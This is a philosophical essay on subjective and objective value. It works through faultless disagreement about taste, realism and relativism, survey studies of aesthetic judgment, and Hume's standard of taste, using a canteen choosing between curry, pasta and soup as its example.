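# Subjective and Objective Value, and Whether Tastes Can Be Argued About or Added Up

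## What makes a value subjective or objective?

Subjective value is the value something has because someone likes or prefers it. Objective value does not depend on what the person judging it likes or thinks. Curry has more subjective value than pasta for a person who prefers curry. The good that a vaccine does a child is a better candidate for objective value, since the vaccine works the same whatever an onlooker likes, although philosophers dispute whether any value is objective. Skoble (2012), in *Subjective vs. Objective Value*, observes that economists call value subjective because they have differing tastes in mind, while philosophers also apply the word "value" to things such as rights, and mean it objectively. The distinction affects whether people can give one another reasons about their tastes, and whether anyone can add up different people's tastes to reach a single choice.

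Both questions come up in a canteen that can cook one dish a day for 100 people. Some want curry, some want pasta and some want soup. One of them, Ann, cannot stand coriander. They also have different physical needs. One diner has a peanut allergy, another has diabetes, and a few do heavy work outdoors and need far more energy than the office staff. Whatever the cook chooses, somebody will get a dish they like less than another, and somebody, not necessarily the same person, may get a dish that is worse for them.

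The proverb *de gustibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about tastes", is a short answer to the question about reasons. The Latin is probably not classical, and the earliest quotation in Wiktionary's entry comes from a legal work that Giuseppe Mascardi published in 1584. The English "There is no accounting for tastes" first appears in Ann Radcliffe's novel *The Mysteries of Udolpho* (1794), according to the dictionary of proverbs cited in hellog's *There is no accounting for tastes* (2022). In the eighteenth century, the Spanish monk Benito Feijoo opened his essay *Razon del gusto* by calling the proverb an axiom that everyone accepts, then argued against it.

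Mascardi explained the proverb by saying that there are as many opinions as there are heads. His explanation is about disagreement, which is only one of the things people mean when they call a matter subjective.

### Three senses of "subjective"

A matter can be subjective because it depends on someone's attitudes, because it differs from person to person, or because people do not agree about it. These senses are distinct, since in some cases only some of them apply, but they are easy to confuse because with food all three usually apply together. For example, Ann hates coriander, her neighbour loves it, and they will never agree on whether the curry is nice.

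The price of a diamond depends on people's attitudes, but it doesn't differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond, that it is carbon and that it is worth $1,000. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth more than $1,000 if everyone thought it was. Even so, the price is the same for Ann as for her neighbour, and either of them can find out what it is.

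The danger of peanuts varies from person to person but does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Peanuts can kill one person and nourish another because their immune systems differ, and neither person can change this by thinking differently about it. Richard Joyce makes the same point about height in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*. A man can be tall for a man but short for a professional basketball player, and neither fact depends on what anyone thinks.

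Whether people agree about a value doesn't determine whether it is objective. People can disagree even when the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Enoch's standard example in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* is the dispute over whether human actions contribute to global warming. People can also agree about a subjective value. If all 100 diners at a table liked salt on their potatoes, the salt would still be valuable there because they liked it.

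Even people who study these senses of "objective" can easily confuse them. Psychologists have surveyed ordinary people on whether they regard morality as objective. *Moral Anti-Realism* interprets many of these surveys as testing whether people think the same moral truths hold for everyone, which is the question about variation between persons.

The definition of objective value refers to the attitudes of the person who judges. A cook judging whether a curry will please Ann, for example, has to get Ann's tastes right, whatever the cook's own tastes are. The definition is limited to the judge's attitudes because a link to someone's mind is not enough to make a thing subjective. People designed every car on the road, but a parked car goes on existing whatever anyone thinks of it. The wrongness of an action also usually depends on mental facts, such as the pain it causes or the intention behind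 it. If every such link counted, almost nothing in ethics could be objective.

"Ann dislikes coriander" is therefore a plain fact about a subjective state. The canteen can find it out by asking her, and it would stay true even if everyone else in the building believed she loved coriander. *Bad taste*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, contrasts "durians are tasty", which on a subjectivist view only expresses the speaker's opinion, with "durians contain sugar", which a laboratory can verify. "Mei finds durians tasty" is a factual claim, like the one about sugar. A survey of the diners' tastes would collect 100 facts of this kind, and the cook could get the survey wrong by asking too few people or misreading the forms.

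### What "the soup is better" can mean

A liking is a felt response to something, such as the enjoyment of a flavour while it is in the mouth. A taste is a lasting disposition to like some things more than others. Ann's distaste for coriander, for example, persists while she is asleep. "Taste" also has an older meaning, which Szécsényi traces through the seventeenth century in *Gustus Spiritualis*. In this sense, taste is an inner faculty for drawing sharp distinctions and taking pleasure in fine things. People who say a friend has "good taste" in wine often mean this faculty, and a person may have it to a high degree while liking the same wines as everyone else.

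A preference is a ranking of one option above another, on any basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference from the claim that one thing is better than another in some impersonal sense, because a preference always belongs to a person or group. It also distinguishes preferring a thing from calling it good, because we can call a single item good without comparing it with another. People often rank the uses of things rather than the things themselves. Someone offered a batch of wood or a crate of bricks will choose differently depending on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

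Economists once explained people's preferences by how much pleasure each option gave them. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. His argument made the ranking, rather than pleasure, the starting point, so an economist can now record that Ben prefers soup to curry without saying whether Ben enjoys soup.

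A judgment is a claim that the person making it puts forward as true. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Theories disagree about whether well-being consists of getting what one prefers, feeling good, or something else. On any of these theories, though, the concept of well-being is distinct from concepts such as judgment and preference, because it makes sense to ask whether the lunch someone prefers is good for him.

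Suppose Ben says, "The soup is better." He may be voicing a liking for the soup, which he is enjoying more than he enjoyed the curry, and it would be odd to ask him for evidence. He may be describing his taste, in which case six months of leaving soups half-finished would be evidence against his claim. He may be stating a preference, and he could rank the soup higher even if he likes the curry more, because curry makes him sleepy in the afternoon. He may be making a judgment about the cooking, for example that the soup has the better balance of salt and acid and that a colleague who denies it has missed something. (Philosophers dispute whether one of two such colleagues must be mistaken or whether theirs could be a "faultless disagreement.") Or he may mean that soup does people more good, a claim about well-being that blood tests could undermine. If Ben meant his liking and Ann hears a claim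 about health, she will answer with facts about sodium that he has no reason to contest.

Some philosophers would say that only some statements that one thing is better than another are about value. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, counts "this knife is better than that one" as a value statement and "chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla" as a report of the speaker's preference. He grants that the flavour itself is mostly objective, since anyone with a working sense of smell will recognise chocolate, and that only the verdict on the flavour is up to the eater. Economists would still use the word "value" for the ice cream, and the choice of word matters little. The distinction between a thing's features and a person's verdict on them is more useful, because it also applies to much more important cases.

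### Facts that need a premise about what matters

Suppose that the soup, with its bread, contains 40 grams of fibre, and that a dietitian tells Ann to eat it. Written out, the advice has this shape:

1. The meal contains 40 grams of fibre.
2. Fibre serves health.
3. Health matters to Ann, or health matters anyway.
4. So Ann should eat the meal.

We can check the first line in a laboratory and the second through nutrition research. (The second may also vary between diners, since some people with bowel disease do badly on a high-fibre diet, but as with the peanuts, this variation doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.) Neither line mentions what anyone should do, and measuring the soup further won't supply that step. The third line supplies it, and its two halves have different implications for a diner who doesn't care about health. If the advice rests on Ann's caring about her health, it doesn't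 apply to that diner, but if health matters anyway, that diner is overlooking something.

Value is conditionally objective when it follows from the facts once an aim is in place. If Ann wants to be healthy, whether the soup serves that aim is an objective question, and both Ann and the dietitian can be wrong about it. J. L. Mackie, the best-known modern critic of objective values, did not dispute this kind of claim. In a passage that Paul Grice discussed in a lecture, reproduced in *Grice e Juvalta* (2025), Mackie explained that the values he denied would be "action-directing absolutely", rather than because of a person's desires and inclinations. He was attacking the second half of the third line, but he could accept the first half, which only records a fact about Ann.

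Even the modest version of the argument has an unstated premise. It is a fact that Ann wants to be healthy, and the effect of fibre is also a fact, but the argument also assumes that people should take the means to their own ends, which most people grant without noticing. The argument also considers only one of Ann's aims. She wants to enjoy her lunch too, and if the soup is full of coriander, which she dislikes, the same form of argument leads to the conclusion that she should leave it.

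Rast gives the pattern a general form. A property P is "better-making" for two things *a* and *b* when this rule holds: if *a* has P and *b* lacks P, then *a* is better than *b*. To justify the verdict that *a* is better, a person needs both the rule and the fact that *a* has the property and *b* does not. In one of his examples, a 24-hour battery makes a phone better than one with an 8-hour battery, for a customer to whom battery life is crucial. The customer can establish the fact by timing the batteries. The rule raises further questions, such as why battery life is so important and how it compares with price, camera and reception. Rast thinks that these questions have better and worse answers, which people reach by assessing whole theories of what makes phones, knives or governments good. Someone who doubts that will still accept his point that the fact alone does not justify the verdict.

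Things usually have several such properties, so it matters how they are weighted. Rast describes a simple scheme that adds up the ratings. A knife with a handle rated 3 and a blade rated 5 is then exactly as good as one with a handle rated 5 and a blade rated 3, because both total 8. A cook who accepts the same ratings but counts the blade double gets 13 for the first knife and 11 for the second.

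Arguments about public policy also combine predictions with judgements of value. Imagine a health programme that is predicted to prevent 20 child deaths a year and cost each household an extra £30 in tax. The argument for the programme also needs the premise that a child's death is bad. Hardly anyone rejects this, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether the death is bad because people care about it or would be bad even if nobody did. Suppose everyone in some country stopped caring what happens to orphans. The case for protecting orphans would be weaker there if the badness depends on people caring, but if it doesn't, the case would be as strong as ever and people there would be failing to see it. The premise that the tax is bad for households depends more obviously on preferences, because they mind it largely for what they would have done with the money.

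Voters then have to weigh the deaths and the taxes on one scale. They can accept both figures, and agree that deaths and taxes both count, yet disagree about whether the programme would be worth £300 a household, or £3,000. The dispute is not entirely subjective, since much of it concerns how many children will live, but a better forecast need not end it.

### Is any value objective all the way down?

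Anyone who keeps asking why a premise matters eventually reaches one, such as "health matters" or "a child's death is bad", that rests on no further premise. The philosopher Catherine Wilson tried to imagine a world in which nothing is better or worse than anything else, but she could not keep it up. The knife that mashed her tomato still seemed terrible, and the soup still seemed delicious. Her difficulty suggests that people value things automatically. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a valuation correct.

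Realists hold that some claims about value are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Enoch defends this view for morality with a joke about a child who says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's dislike was the only reason not to eat spinach, and he has imagined it away. The joke fails if a man instead says he is glad he did not grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery and slavery is wrong. Enoch also tests for objectivity with "what if" questions. If everyone wore top hats, they would not be out of fashion, but if everyone thought smoking harmless, it would still cause cancer. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would likewise still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it. Religious claims pass the same tests for many believers without that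 making any religion true, so he concludes only that people intend moral claims to be objectively true, which leaves open whether any of them are. Realists also have to explain how a fact independent of everyone's attitudes could place a demand on anyone, how people come to know such facts, and why moral disagreement lasts. Enoch suggests that disagreement lasts partly because people tend to believe what suits their interests, as when the rich favour property rights and the poor favour the welfare state, but he concedes that he has no complete account of which disagreements count against objectivity.

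Subjectivists hold that value comes from people's attitudes. In the narrow sense common among philosophers, subjectivism is the view that "stealing is wrong" reports the speaker's own disapproval. Two other views also reject objective values. A. J. Ayer thought that the sentence expresses disapproval without stating anything true or false, while Mackie thought that it claims an objective truth but that no such truth exists. As Mizzoni points out in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, Mackie agreed with the realists about what ordinary moral judgments presuppose, but held that what they presuppose is a myth. All these views are attractive because they can easily explain the demands that values make as coming from what people care about. One of Enoch's arguments against them, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Taking Morality Seriously*, starts from a stray dog that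 one person wants to look after until the owner turns up and another wants to torture. When two people differ only in preference, as over where to have lunch, it is fair to look for an impartial solution. Here the first person should not compromise at all, so the argument concludes that the conflict cannot be one of preference. A subjectivist can reply that some attitudes rule out compromise, and that a person's present attitudes may lead her to condemn cruelty everywhere, even where people approve of it. Mackie allowed that something would still be missing. In a passage in *J. L. Mackie*, a collection of his quotations, he wrote that only a world with objective values would contain something to back up people's concerns.

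One view is that a thing is good if suitable judges would respond to it in the right way. The standard example in ethics is Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory: an act is right if an observer with full information and no personal stake would approve of it. Joyce uses the theory to show that value can depend on attitudes without varying between speakers. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", goodness would depend entirely on one man's mind, but a given claim about goodness would still be true for all speakers or false for all of them. The same holds for claims about what Firth's observer would approve of. The view lets ordinary people be mistaken, as realism does, and ties value to the responses of minds, as subjectivism does. Whether it makes value objective depends on the definition of "objective". Value would not depend on what the person judging happens to like, but it would still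 depend on some responses, and Enoch requires independence from all of them. Defenders of the view have to say which judges are suitable without relying on a prior idea of what is good, or the account is circular. They also need some reason to think that suitable judges would agree. If two fully informed and impartial observers could approve of different things, then either there is no answer in that case or the answer is relative to the observer.

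A person can hold different positions about different values. Enoch is a realist about discrimination but thinks the value of spinach depends on the person eating it. Julio Costa-Rossetti drew a similar distinction in an 1886 Latin handbook of ethics, which Wiktionary quotes. He wrote that taste cannot settle a moral controversy and that it is absurd to apply the proverb about tastes to morals. A canteen cook could consistently think that coriander is bad only for the diners who dislike it, and that an allergic reaction is bad for a diner whatever anyone thinks of it.

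## When two people disagree about a taste, is either of them mistaken?

The diners may keep arguing about coriander even if the cook is right that it is bad only for those who dislike it. Ann's neighbour Carl tries the curry and says, "This is tasty." Ann tries it and says, "No, it isn't." They seem to disagree, since Ann's "no" rejects what Carl has just said. But it is hard to see what mistake either has made, since Carl loves coriander, Ann loathes it, and both tasted the same dish carefully.

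Philosophers call such a case a faultless disagreement. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines it as a situation with a thinker A, a thinker B and a proposition p (the content of a judgment, such as that the curry is tasty) that meets two conditions:

- A believes that p, and B believes that not-p.
- Neither A nor B has made a mistake.

The definition allows for mistakes about taste. Carl would be at fault, for example, if he had a heavy cold or were thinking of last week's curry. Kölbel claims only that some disagreements about taste can be faultless. He then sets out a short proof that no disagreement about taste can be faultless.

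### The proof that somebody is always wrong

The proof has two premises. One is the equivalence schema: it is true that p if and only if p. Someone who says it is true that the curry contains coriander has claimed exactly as much as someone who says that the curry contains coriander. The other premise is that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. Kölbel means that there is always a reason against holding an untrue belief, though other reasons could outweigh it. Applied to the curry, the argument runs:

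1. Carl believes that the curry is tasty, and Ann believes that it is not.
2. Suppose the curry is tasty. By the equivalence schema, it is then not true that the curry isn't tasty. Ann believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake.
3. Suppose instead that the curry is not tasty. Then it is not true that the curry is tasty. Carl believes something untrue, so he has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

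Nothing here depends on curry, so the same steps apply to a dispute about whether Matisse was a better painter than Picasso.

Changing the logic doesn't help much. Intuitionist logicians do not assume that every proposition is either true or false, so they reject the move to line 4. But they accept a similar proof. If neither diner is mistaken, the curry cannot be tasty, because if it were, Ann would be mistaken. And if it is not tasty, Carl is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption that neither is. An intuitionist can therefore decline to say that one of the two is mistaken, as the philosopher Crispin Wright proposed, but must still deny that both are free of error. Kölbel objects that this does not explain why both diners seem blameless.

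### Keeping the proof: realism and contextualism

Realists about taste accept the proof and conclude that either Carl or Ann is wrong about the curry, even if nobody can ever find out which. But they don't explain why people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't look for an error.

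On a milder realism, which Wright defended in 1992, one of the diners has a false belief but neither did anything wrong in forming it. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, distinguishes two senses in which a belief can be faultless. The person may have formed it properly, whether or not it is true, or the belief may be true. A juror who weighs misleading evidence well and convicts an innocent man is faultless only in the first sense. He went wrong because he lacked some information, but Carl and Ann have both eaten the curry and could both read the recipe. Kölbel asks how a flawless method could lead a fully informed person to a falsehood. A realist could answer that one of the two palates is less reliable, but would then have to say what makes it less reliable without simply citing the judgments it leads to.

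Contextualists also accept the proof, but they deny that it applies to Carl and Ann. On their view, "tasty" works somewhat like "I", which refers to a different person depending on who says it. Carl said that the curry is tasty to Carl, and Ann said that it isn't tasty to Ann. Both claims are true, and there is no proposition that one of them accepts and the other rejects.

This view makes Ann's "no" hard to understand. If Carl had said, "I like this curry", it would be odd for Ann to answer, "No, I don't." Kölbel, who calls the view indexical relativism, adds a case about changing one's mind. On Monday a man believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and also that he himself prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he looks at more paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks Matisse is better. He will now say that one of his Monday beliefs was false, because Matisse isn't better, and that the other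 was true, because he did prefer Matisse at the time. He could not say this if the two beliefs had the same content. The case is more persuasive for painters than for food, since someone who has gone off coriander can say "I used to find it tasty" without retracting anything.

Dan López de Sa tries to repair contextualism by adding that speakers assume their tastes are similar. Carl still speaks of his own taste, but he and Ann regard themselves as disagreeing because each assumes the other shares their standard. Palmira reports the usual criticism, that people can disagree about a food even when they know their tastes differ or have never spoken to each other. Ann and Carl have eaten side by side for years, so the repair doesn't fit them. Even where it does fit, the conflict is between the two people's assumptions about each other, and the propositions they believe remain compatible.

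### Changing a premise: relativism and expressivism

Relativists hold that Carl and Ann are talking about the same proposition, but that its truth depends on a standard of taste. Kölbel keeps the equivalence schema and revises the other premise, so that a mistake is believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. A perspective assigns truth or falsity to propositions. That the curry is tasty is true in Carl's perspective but not in Ann's, so neither is mistaken. Kölbel compares this with a theory of tense on which "it is raining" expresses a single proposition that is true at some times and false at others.

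People can still be wrong about taste on this view, because their reactions limit which perspective they can have. Someone disgusted by anchovies does not have a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. Someone who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but never wants to eat it does not understand the word. Everyone's perspective gives the same answer about the number of chairs in a room, and the original proof works in that case.

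Relativists have difficulty saying what Ann should think of Carl. Palmira points out that they have each person assess all beliefs, including other people's, by his or her own standard. By Ann's standard it is false that the curry is tasty, so she has to regard Carl's belief as false. If a belief is faultless because it is true, she also has to regard him as at fault. She can avoid this by judging the truth of his belief by her standard and his conduct by his, but then she has to tell him, "What you believe is untrue, and you have made no mistake." That is coherent, but it denies the link between untruth and error that made the original premise so hard to deny.

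It is also unclear whether relativists have preserved the disagreement. Suppose Carl accepts on Monday that it is raining and Ann rejects it on Tuesday. On the theory of tense that Kölbel uses as his model, they have taken opposite attitudes to the same proposition, but they don't disagree about the weather, so opposite attitudes are not enough for disagreement. John MacFarlane's version of relativism does better because it ties truth to the standard of whoever is assessing the claim. If Carl and Ann differ about a taste, no single assessor can count both as right. But this makes it harder to call both faultless. Palmira notes that MacFarlane does not offer faultless disagreement as a reason for relativism, whereas Kölbel and Peter Lasersohn do.

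Huw Price has asked what would happen to conversation if disagreement never indicated a mistake. People would have less reason to argue, and would lose the benefits of arguing, such as learning what others know and catching their own errors. Kölbel agrees, but answers that a sensible community would keep the rule that disagreement indicates a mistake when people talk about chairs and drop it when they talk about the taste of sardines, since it would be crazy to require people with different constitutions to agree about that. This is a good answer, but it leaves Ann with little reason to say "no" to Carl.

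Expressivists question whether "the curry is tasty" is the kind of sentence that can be true. For A. J. Ayer it only voices an attitude, much as "yum" does, so neither premise applies to it. But by the same reasoning, Carl and Ann do not contradict each other, any more than "yum" contradicts "yuck". Ayer accepted that people cannot really dispute about value. He thought that when they seem to, they are arguing about some related fact, such as whether the cook used fresh coriander. The view also makes it hard to explain why "If the curry is tasty, I'll have seconds" makes sense when "If yum, I'll have seconds" does not.

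Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have tried to build a logic for attitudes, so that judgments of taste can contradict one another without being strictly true or false. Kölbel replies that the proof can then be restated without the word "true", using only the principle that if not-p, it is a mistake to judge that p. An expressivist who wants Carl and Ann to contradict each other will find that principle hard to reject.

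Expressivists can instead question Kölbel's definition of disagreement. Two people who want incompatible things are in conflict even if they share every belief. The canteen cooks one dish a day, so it cannot satisfy both Carl, who likes coriander, and Ann, who dislikes it. This conflict explains much of what is at stake when they argue, but Ann's "no" would still sound like a rejection if each of them cooked at home.

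A hybrid view, Expressive-Relativism, combines the two approaches. It holds that "the curry is tasty" both states a proposition whose truth depends on a standard of taste and expresses an attitude to the curry. On this view, Carl and Ann are faultless because each speaks truly by their own standard, and they disagree because they express opposed attitudes. This explains why they seem to disagree and why neither seems mistaken, but it requires a more complicated theory of the ordinary word "tasty". The view also has to explain why opposed likings amount to a disagreement, when nobody thinks that a hungry person disagrees with a full one.

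None of these views keeps everything that seemed true of Carl and Ann. Palmira suspects that the case cannot help us choose between them, because contextualists, realists and relativists all fail to explain faultless disagreement if it is described strictly, and if it is described more loosely, it has no bearing on which theory of "tasty" is right. For lunch, contextualism seems to give up the least. Once Carl knows about Ann and coriander, he loses little by taking her "no" to mean "not to me". Contextualism fits painting less well, because people study paintings, revise their opinions and call their earlier ones wrong.

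### What people say when asked

These theories all start from intuitions, usually those of philosophers. Since Hume and Kant, many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people treat beauty differently from flavour. On this view, people accept that nobody is wrong about food, but think that someone who finds a great painting ugly has missed something.

In France in 2012, Cova and Pain gave 60 undergraduates 15 descriptions of people disagreeing about a fact (whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*), the taste of a food, or the beauty of something such as the *Mona Lisa*. The students could answer that one person was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong because it made no sense to speak of correctness and everyone was entitled to an opinion. Most said that one person was right in the factual disputes. For food and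 beauty, most said that neither was right or wrong, and they chose this answer about as often for beauty as for food. The researchers then asked 20 other people to think of something they found very beautiful and imagine somebody denying its beauty. Only 10% said that one of the two had to be wrong.

Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, a study of more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Answers varied considerably from place to place, but overall most people did not treat their own judgments of beauty as right or wrong for everyone.

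The result weakens the argument that realism about beauty is common sense, but it is less useful for choosing among the other theories. A relativist or contextualist might expect people to say that both are right, and an expressivist might expect "neither", which was the popular answer in the French studies. But that answer also included the statement that everyone is entitled to an opinion, which almost anyone would agree with. People's answers may also not match their behavior. Someone who ticks "neither" on a questionnaire may still try to convince a friend that a film is dreadful.

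Shoppers are more divided. In *Discrepant Beliefs About Quality and Taste*, Spiller and Belogolova (2015) ran three online studies with 200 people each. Participants imagined that prices were equal and chose between two leading brands in each of four product categories, from a list of 16 that ranged from beer to laptops. They then said whether one brand was objectively better or the choice was a matter of opinion or taste.

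| Study | One brand is better | Matter of opinion or taste | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% | 9% |

These totals reflect disagreement about the same pair of brands, rather than universal agreement that, say, laptops differ in quality and beers in taste. Among those who gave an opinion, the less popular answer had between 35% and 39% support on average.

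In the three studies, people who thought one brand was better were willing to pay 45%, 70% and 103% more than the other participants to get their favourite instead of the alternative, even after Spiller and Belogolova allowed for how strongly they preferred it. In the two studies where people explained their own choices, words such as "I" and "my" made up about 9% of the explanations, and the share was 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower among people who saw a difference in quality. That fits the contextualist idea that people who talk about taste are talking partly about themselves, although it doesn't show that "tasty" means "tasty to me".

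People's answers also depend on what they are comparing. In another study, 201 people looked at three hotels. Hotel J scored three out of five for both rooms and service, hotel K scored three for rooms and five for service, and hotel L scored five for rooms and three for service. On a 100-point scale, participants placed the comparisons with J about 32 points closer to "objective quality" than the comparison of K with L. K and L are each at least as good as J on both scores, but to rank K against L a guest has to decide whether rooms or service matters more.

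In the third brand study, Spiller and Belogolova asked some participants to explain why someone else had picked the brand they themselves had rejected. These participants were less likely to see differences in quality than those who explained a choice that matched their own. If Ann tried to work out why Carl likes the curry, she might conclude that neither of them was wrong.

### Could food be objectively good?

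Most of the views so far assume that realism about curry is strange. Loeb (2003), in *Gastronomic Realism*, asks why it should seem any stranger than realism about morals. A gastronomic realist thinks that some foods are better than others whatever anybody believes. "Better" here doesn't mean better liked, healthier, cheaper or more ethically produced.

Loeb, who rejects moral realism, argues that the standard arguments for it work about as well for food. Moral realists say that people experience wrongness as a feature of the world. Diners also experience a dish as good or bad, and they wonder whether they have picked the best thing on the menu as well as whether they will enjoy it. Moral realists explain disagreement by ignorance, prejudice and lack of training. A gastronomic realist can say that a child who has never tasted tripe is in no position to rank it below macaroni cheese. Loeb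 imagines a boy who thought haggis excellent until he learned what was in it, and suggests that the boy's first judgment was more accurate because the discovery distracted him. People also agree about food in many cases, and nobody recommends sand or sulphur. Moral realists say that a man's bad character can explain what he did. A gastronomic realist can say that ketchup-and-onion ice cream would be awful, and that this is why no company sells it.

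A more recent exchange includes a cruder version of the same comparison. In *Morality is Objective* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that torture seems to be wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and that people should trust how things seem until they have a reason not to, as they do when they see a table. He added that disagreement doesn't rule out objective truth, since people also disagree about physics, and that moral facts are no odder than consciousness or mathematics. If evolution shaped people's moral beliefs, he argued, it also gave them the intelligence to correct those beliefs.

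A parody posted online keeps almost every sentence of the essay but replaces morality with deliciousness. In the parody, fresh bread just seems delicious whatever anyone thinks of it, and disagreement about food doesn't rule out objective deliciousness, since people also disagree about physics. Its reply to a case like Ann's is that a gene may make coriander repulsive to her at first, but on reflection she could discover that it is objectively tasty. In a closing note, the author rejects objective tastiness, leans against moral realism without being confident about it, and says the parody was meant to show that the original argument proves too much.

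If the two arguments are parallel, anyone who rejects the conclusion about bread needs a reason to accept the one about torture. This does not show that moral realism is false. Loeb was tempted to use the comparison to refute moral realism, but he withheld judgment, partly because gastronomic realism turned out to be more defensible than he expected.

A moral realist can answer that the parody starts from a false premise. Bentham's Bulldog says at the outset that the tastiness of ice cream depends on the eater, and Enoch's "what if" test supports him. If everyone came to love rotten salmon and it stopped making people ill, it would be natural to say it had become tasty. But many people would say torture was still wrong even if everyone came to enjoy watching it. If food doesn't seem to have value independently of eaters, then trusting how things seem does not lead to gastronomic realism.

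I think this answer works against the parody, but it leaves the realist with a weaker case. The points about disagreement, oddness and evolution could equally defend a belief in objective deliciousness, so they are not evidence for objective wrongness. The realist's remaining support is the intuition that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Subjectivists can share that intuition and explain it by people's present attitudes.

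Another answer is that moral demands apply to people whatever they want, while no fact about coriander could oblige Ann to eat it. Loeb mentions this possible difference in a footnote, but argues that it may matter less than realists suppose. If coriander turned out to be objectively excellent, Ann could reasonably go on avoiding it, and Loeb thinks that a person who learned the moral facts would likewise still have to decide whether to live by them. A realist will reply that someone who knows that cruelty is wrong and doesn't care is open to criticism, while Ann isn't. But this reply relies on the most disputed part of moral realism, the claim that some demands bind people regardless of their desires, which Mackie found incredible.

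Comparisons with food cannot settle whether there are such demands. In the comments on *Morality is Objective*, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell argues that some goals, such as preventing misery, are more worth having than others, and that this is no more mysterious than some beliefs being better justified than others. Peter Wildeford replies that standards for belief serve the goal of having accurate beliefs, and asks what standard makes a goal good. Chappell responds that rules for learning from experience, such as expecting the future to resemble the past in some ways and not in others, are just as hard to ground, and few people are willing to give those up. If Chappell is right, someone can consistently be a realist about cruelty and think that Ann and Carl are both right about the curry. If Wildeford is right, moral claims also depend on a standard that somebody has to supply, though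 that standard may be far more widely shared than a taste for coriander.

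## Can one person's taste be better than another's?

Although few people in the surveys by Cova and colleagues treated beauty as a matter of right and wrong, people often say that someone has good or bad taste. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz asked a representative US sample of 241 people whether they had ever said or thought that one person had better taste than another in things such as novels, music and films. The 224 (93%) who said yes were then asked what they meant by good taste. A quarter meant liking what they themselves liked, and about 26% meant being able to tell good art from bad. Nearly 15% mentioned what most people like or approve of, and only three people mentioned experts.

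The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the same tension in 1757 and sided with the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, he wrote his essay on taste in some haste because withdrawing two other essays had left his book too thin to bind. He made nearly 200 small corrections over the next twenty years but never changed the argument.

### Hume's argument

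Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, first sets out the case that no taste is better than another. A sentiment, his word for a feeling, refers to nothing beyond itself, so all the different sentiments that one object causes are right. An opinion does refer to something outside itself, so only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject can be true. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind of the person looking, and the proverb is right that arguing about tastes is pointless.

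Hume then points out that people don't stick to the view that all tastes are equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People treat tastes as equal only when the two works are close in merit. This shows that people do rank tastes, but a common reaction can still be a prejudice. Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has outlasted Addison's essays with most readers.

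Hume therefore has to explain how one feeling can be better than another when no feeling is true or false. His explanation has five steps:

1. Beauty is a feeling, and not a quality of objects.
2. Some qualities of objects are naturally suited to cause that feeling in people.
3. These qualities may be faint or mixed with others, and many people are in no condition to notice them.
4. So some people's feelings respond more fully than other people's to what is in a work.
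5. The joint verdict of the people who respond best is the standard of taste.

The second step is a claim about human psychology, which Hume supports with experience. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still did in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite every change of government, religion and language, which fashion could not explain. The rules of art are generalisations from such cases, so critics have to give up a rule if the "faults" it condemns turn out to please people.

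For the third step, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at both. When somebody empties the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume calls the kinsmen's ability delicacy, the first of his five marks of a good judge. The second is practice, because first impressions of an unfamiliar kind of art are confused. The third is comparison, since a person who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. The fourth is freedom from prejudice, which means ignoring whether the author is a friend and taking the point of view of the audience the work was made for. The fifth is good sense, which the judge needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

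Even good judges will differ, and Hume thinks two kinds of difference are blameless. One comes from temperament. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people prefer comedy to tragedy all their lives. The other comes from the customs of an age or country. Hume's contemporaries found it hard to warm to ancient poems in which princesses fetch water, and he blames neither the poems nor the readers. He says no standard could settle either kind of difference. He makes an exception for morals. If a poet describes cruelty without showing disapproval, Hume counts that as a real defect in the poem.

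If one person prefers curry and another prefers pasta, that looks like a difference of temperament for which neither is to blame. Hume's theory applies more naturally to two people who both love curry but disagree about which of two curries is better.

### Detecting a flavour and ranking a dish

The key in the cask proves that the kinsmen detected something the bystanders missed, but not that leather makes wine worse. A person could be excellent at detecting what is in a wine without having any special authority on whether it makes the wine better or worse.

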